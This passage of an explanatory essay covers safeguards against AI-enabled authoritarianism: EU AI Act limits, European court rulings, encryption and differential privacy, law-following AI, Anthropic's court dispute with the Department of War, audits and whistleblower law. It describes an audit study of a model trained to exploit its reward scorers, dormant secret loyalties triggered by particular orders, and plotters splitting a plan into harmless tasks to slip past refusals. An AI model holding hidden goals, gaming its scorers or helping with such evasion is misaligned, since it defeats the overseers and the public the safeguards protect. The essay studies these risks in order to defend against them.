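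The philosopher Philip Pettit makes a more direct objection in *Republicanism* (1997), arguing that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. He calls this domination, and his standard example is a slave with a kind master. The woman in the valley is in a similar position, since she keeps her freedom only as long as the council allows it.

This won't persuade people who care only about welfare, and a family that was starving under an elected government might sensibly prefer the council. If everyone knew the council would always be wise and kind, the remaining objections would still be real but perhaps less serious than a famine or a major war. Nobody could know this, so the case against giving any actual council such power is much stronger.

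### When pressure to conform is acceptable

No society could function if everyone resisted every pressure to conform. Drivers have to keep to the same side of the road, and scientists are right to shun colleagues who invent data. Shared norms let strangers trust each other without a police officer present. In experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000), people could put money into a pot that benefited the whole group. Contributions fell over time when nobody could penalise those who gave little, but rose when players could pay to fine them.

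Group pressure can also enforce bad norms. When Gächter and other colleagues ran similar experiments in 16 cities, players in some cities also fined the people who had given the most. So it isn't enough to say that pressure helps people cooperate. Three questions help distinguish reasonable pressure from domination.

- **Can people leave?** A monk may live under stricter rules than most prisoners, but he can go home. The option has to be affordable, however. Someone who leaves a closed sect may lose every friend and relative she has, and nobody could leave a world government.
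- **Can they contest the rule?** This means being able to challenge it before somebody with the power to change it. The woman in the valley could complain about the dam but not contest it, because nobody could overrule the council.
- **Is the penalty in proportion?** Neighbours who stop inviting a rude man to dinner are reacting in proportion. If every employer and bank shuts him out over one joke, they aren't.

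The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied villages that had shared fishing grounds, pastures or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that these villages usually began with light penalties and increased them for repeat offenders. Most people affected by the rules could also help to change them. A fisherman might feel strong pressure to conform, but he could argue his case at the next meeting. The bank depositors in Henan lost their freedom to travel because they wanted their savings back, and they had no workable way to appeal against their red health codes.

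Some rules have to apply everywhere, so people can't leave to escape them. If a home-made virus could kill billions, no country could safely exempt itself from a ban on making one. People living under the kind of policing Bostrom describes would therefore depend heavily on being able to contest it. They would need the ban to stay narrow and somebody outside the police force to have the power to overrule its decisions.

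## Which safeguards keep dissent possible

If a police computer wrongly flags someone, that person needs an authority outside the police that can overrule the flag. Many safeguards don't provide one. Sania and colleagues list "symbolic safeguards" among the features of authoritarianism that AI systems can reinforce. A safeguard is more useful if the people who must obey it would not gain by dropping it.

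### European limits on scoring and identification

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is meant to limit detection and penalties. Its bans took effect in February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Use of AI | What the Act forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | Scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life | Scores for a related purpose, such as a credit check based on past debts |
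| Live face recognition by police in public places | Most uses | Searches for missing people, serious suspects, terrorists and imminent threats to life, normally with prior approval from a court or independent authority |
| Searching recordings for a face | Untargeted police searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person | Searches for a particular suspect |
| Inferring political opinions from faces or other biometric data | Nearly all uses | Inferring them from what people write, though data protection law may forbid it |

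The rule on searching recordings had not taken effect by late 2026. The Act also excludes AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that calls its critics a security threat may avoid its rules. Each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies. The Act covers only AI, but the officials in Henan seem to have needed little more than a database edit to turn depositors' health codes red.

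Hungary soon tested the EU's AI Act. In March 2025 it passed a law that banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Civil rights groups argued that this broke EU law, but police could try to avoid the Act's ban on live identification by matching photographs afterwards. By most estimates, well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, and the police later said they wouldn't fine them. The size of the crowd may have protected the marchers more than the Act did.

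### A ruling that Russia could ignore

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who faced prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, and a week later they arrested him in the metro. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €280, for not giving notice of his demonstration.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin couldn't prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law didn't require them to record its use. The court accepted that the police had used it, since the government didn't deny it or otherwise explain how officers had found him so quickly. Without that inference, he might have lost the privacy claim, so a duty to log every search matters even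 where courts are willing to infer that a search took place.

The ruling had little effect in Russia, which had left the Council of Europe the year before and had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments. Protesters can cite it in the 46 countries that still accept the court's authority, but a government could remove this safeguard too by leaving the Council.

### Records that a ruler can't get

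Technical safeguards can protect people from officials who ignore the law. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt it. A state might be able to read everything that 16 million people say for only about $76 million a year, but it first needs access to their words. If messages are encrypted, the police may have to break into phones one at a time.

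Encryption usually doesn't hide who contacted whom, and a government can ban it or demand access to encrypted data. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest protection for cloud data from British users, after the government reportedly issued a secret order for access.

Data minimisation means collecting only what a service needs and deleting it soon afterwards. It limits the records a new government inherits, though that government can still start collecting its own. If a railway keeps its records for 30 days, a new government can look up 60 journeys by somebody who takes two trains a day, compared with about 3,650 if the railway keeps them for five years. Dutch officials had recorded residents' religion for decades before the German invasion of 1940, and the occupiers used the registers to find Jews.

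In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Fazl Barez, Isaac Friend and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers have neglected safeguards that protect dissent. They call for more work on privacy, on explaining how models reach decisions, and on tools that help people mislead surveillance systems.

One of the privacy methods they want to improve, differential privacy, adds random noise to data. A simple version lets a government learn how many critics it has without learning who they are. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers honestly if it lands heads, and otherwise lets a second toss choose between yes and no. If 30% of people are critics, the share who say they are will be:

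0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%

If 40% of people answer yes, officials can calculate that the true figure is 30%, but anyone who said yes can claim the coin decided their answer. This protection depends on the people running the survey, since officials who watch the tosses can tell which answers the coin decided. Barez and colleagues propose a research programme, so their paper is better evidence that defences are missing than that they would work against a state that jails people for using them.

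### Notice and appeal

People also need to know when they face a penalty and why, and to be able to challenge it before someone independent. EU data protection law gives people a right to human review of many important decisions that are fully automated. This helps only if the reviewer has time to reach a different decision.

A ruler can make appeals useless by letting them take too long. If software wrongly flags 9,999 people in a city, as in the earlier example, a tribunal that hears 20 cases a day needs about 500 working days to clear them. People with a red code would wait up to two years to travel. If the law instead suspended each penalty until the hearing, the government would bear the burden of delay and have a reason to hire more judges. That makes sense for travel bans and frozen accounts, but not when the person may be about to set off a bomb.

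### AI that refuses

These safeguards don't stop a president who has replaced his officials with obedient AI agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as people in the same jobs should. If a president told such an agent to cancel an election, it would check whether he had the authority. Because the standard is the law, the developer wouldn't have to invent its own, and courts could settle disputes about what the law required.

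Requiring AI to follow the law is a weak safeguard if the ruler controls the law. In 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, so an AI that simply followed German law would have carried out most of his orders.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants them to do more than obey the law. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company tries to train into Claude. One passage, quoted in the California Law Review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

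OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets "red-line principles" instead. The company's models should "never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms", such as crimes against humanity and terrorism. The company updated the document in August 2026, but the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to the red lines. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the red lines also include a promise that the company will never use hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to deliberately make answers less objective. The promise wouldn't cover a slant that came from the training data.

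There is little public evidence on whether models would obey these rules during a real power grab. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced early results on how well its models followed the document across a broad range of situations, but that is a much easier test than facing a plot whose organisers hide their aim. A better test would be to give a model the same task, such as moving troops to the capital, with and without signs that the order was illegitimate, and compare its answers.

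A plotter could also divide his plan into 20 harmless-looking tasks. If a model has a 10% chance of recognising and refusing each one, the chance that it refuses at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But he may be able to take any refused task to two other companies' models. He is then blocked only if all three models refuse the same task, and if their refusals are independent, the chance of that across 20 tasks is about 2%. Refusal therefore works much better if most capable models have the same rule.

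The rule is also easy to remove. Anthropic wants Claude to put human oversight above its other ethical principles, so Claude may decline to help but shouldn't undermine the people properly entitled to correct it. This is a reasonable precaution while developers still make mistakes in training, but it leaves the safeguard in the hands of whoever controls the training. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that the constitution isn't a binding statement or a source of legal liability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend. He is probably right, since mistaken rules would also become hard to fix, but keeping it easy to amend leaves this safeguard easy to delete.

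Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover every model the company makes. It is written for the models the general public can use, and the company says some specialised models "don't fully fit" it. An automated army would probably use specialised models.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on the use of its AI model, Claude. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it must allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or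 directly see how the department used Claude.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. If Anthropic is right about surveillance, an AI that merely followed the law would give Americans too little protection. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

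The department held that a private supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the department may carry out. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty about military operations. The concern is serious because people could die if a model refused to work during a battle.

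Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

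The department had issued the label under two laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She agreed that the department could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could impose such broad penalties. She also found that it should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first. As Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains, the department had misunderstood how Claude worked, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake.

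On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other label by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that this law doesn't require a bad motive. It was enough that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the law did require malicious intent.

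The two courts seem to disagree about the danger, since Lin found that Anthropic has no secret access to Claude once the government has installed it. But Anthropic still trains each new version and could change what a later one does, so what the majority fears is possible in principle. Lin, however, saw no reason to believe the company would sabotage its own product.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the full court still hadn't decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse thought it probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive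 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Claude. The same court had refused in April to suspend the label while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. In an interview reposted as Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, a senior department official, said on 20 November that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities".

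The dispute shows that a company can refuse a powerful customer and survive, but also that a government can penalize refusal. A smaller company might give in at the first threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

### Access, audits and whistleblowers

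Other safeguards are meant to stop one group from having far better AI than everyone who might resist it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who described how AI could replace a coup plotter's accomplices, recommend that developers share their best systems with several independent bodies. A parliamentary committee could then use AI as good as the president's to search thousands of military contracts for signs of a plot.

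Wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse a system, for example to make a biological weapon. Developers can reduce this risk by letting approved bodies use a monitored service instead of giving them a copy of the model. But a service is easy to cut off. A committee that gets its AI through the president's office could lose it just when it starts to find something, so it needs its own contract and budget.

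Outside auditors could check models for secret loyalties, which are hidden goals that make a model serve one person. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested a similar kind of audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find the problem. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three discovered the hidden goal. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, failed to find it.

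This is encouraging evidence that audits can work if auditors get full access. But the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody was trying to stop them. A loyalty that stays dormant until a particular order arrives could be much harder to detect. Auditors must also check that the model running in a ministry is the one they inspected. They can compare digital fingerprints of the two files, unless the government classifies the system and locks them out.

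Whistleblowers may know about a plot that auditors would miss. If 50 engineers know of a secret loyalty and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. If AI has taken over most of their work and only five people know, that chance falls to about 23%. Legal protection that raised each person's chance of reporting to 20% would increase the chance of at least one report to 67%. Whistleblower protection therefore matters more as companies automate their own research, even though it protects fewer people.

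California has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. Its law covers staff who deal with serious safety incidents and report a catastrophic danger, meaning one that could cause mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage through causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or AI that escapes control. An engineer who discovered that an AI system had a hidden loyalty to her chief executive might not qualify. Legislators could fix this by naming secret loyalties in the law. An engineer reporting a president's plot would also need to be able to report it to a body the president doesn't control.

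### Who should have the last word

Almost all of these measures give somebody more power. A government that supervises AI companies closely enough to stop a coup by a chief executive could use the same authority against a company that refuses to help with surveillance. The Defense Production Act threat shows that this is a practical concern.

Dividing oversight powers can reduce the danger of central control. An auditor could be allowed to inspect a model and publish its findings, but not to tell the company what the model should do. It could report to the legislature and the courts as well as the president. This would slow oversight, and it wouldn't help much if one party controlled all three. Leaving companies unsupervised is also risky, because only insiders could then spot a model's secret loyalty.

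The opposite complaint is that nobody elected Anthropic. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Washington appeals court held that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the risks of military AI. A Lawfare essay asks where a company gets the authority to write a "constitution" at all, since constitutions normally limit rulers to protect the people they rule. OpenAI similarly worries that it would be judging morality on a very broad scale if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society.

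The complaint that nobody elected Anthropic is fairly weak while several suppliers compete, but it would become much stronger if a government depended on one. Nobody elected the soldier who refuses to fire on protesters either, and few people think he should shoot. Like him, Anthropic could withhold its help but couldn't order the department to do anything, and the department could buy from its competitors. But it takes many soldiers, each deciding separately, to stop an army, whereas a few people at one company can decide how millions of copies of a model will behave.

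It is also weaker when the refusal is narrow and public, because voters and legislators can see what the company won't do and argue about it. Congress could go further and ban the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic would then be refusing to break a law passed by elected representatives, its competitors would have to refuse too, and a president who wanted the surveillance would have to win a vote to change the law or openly defy it.
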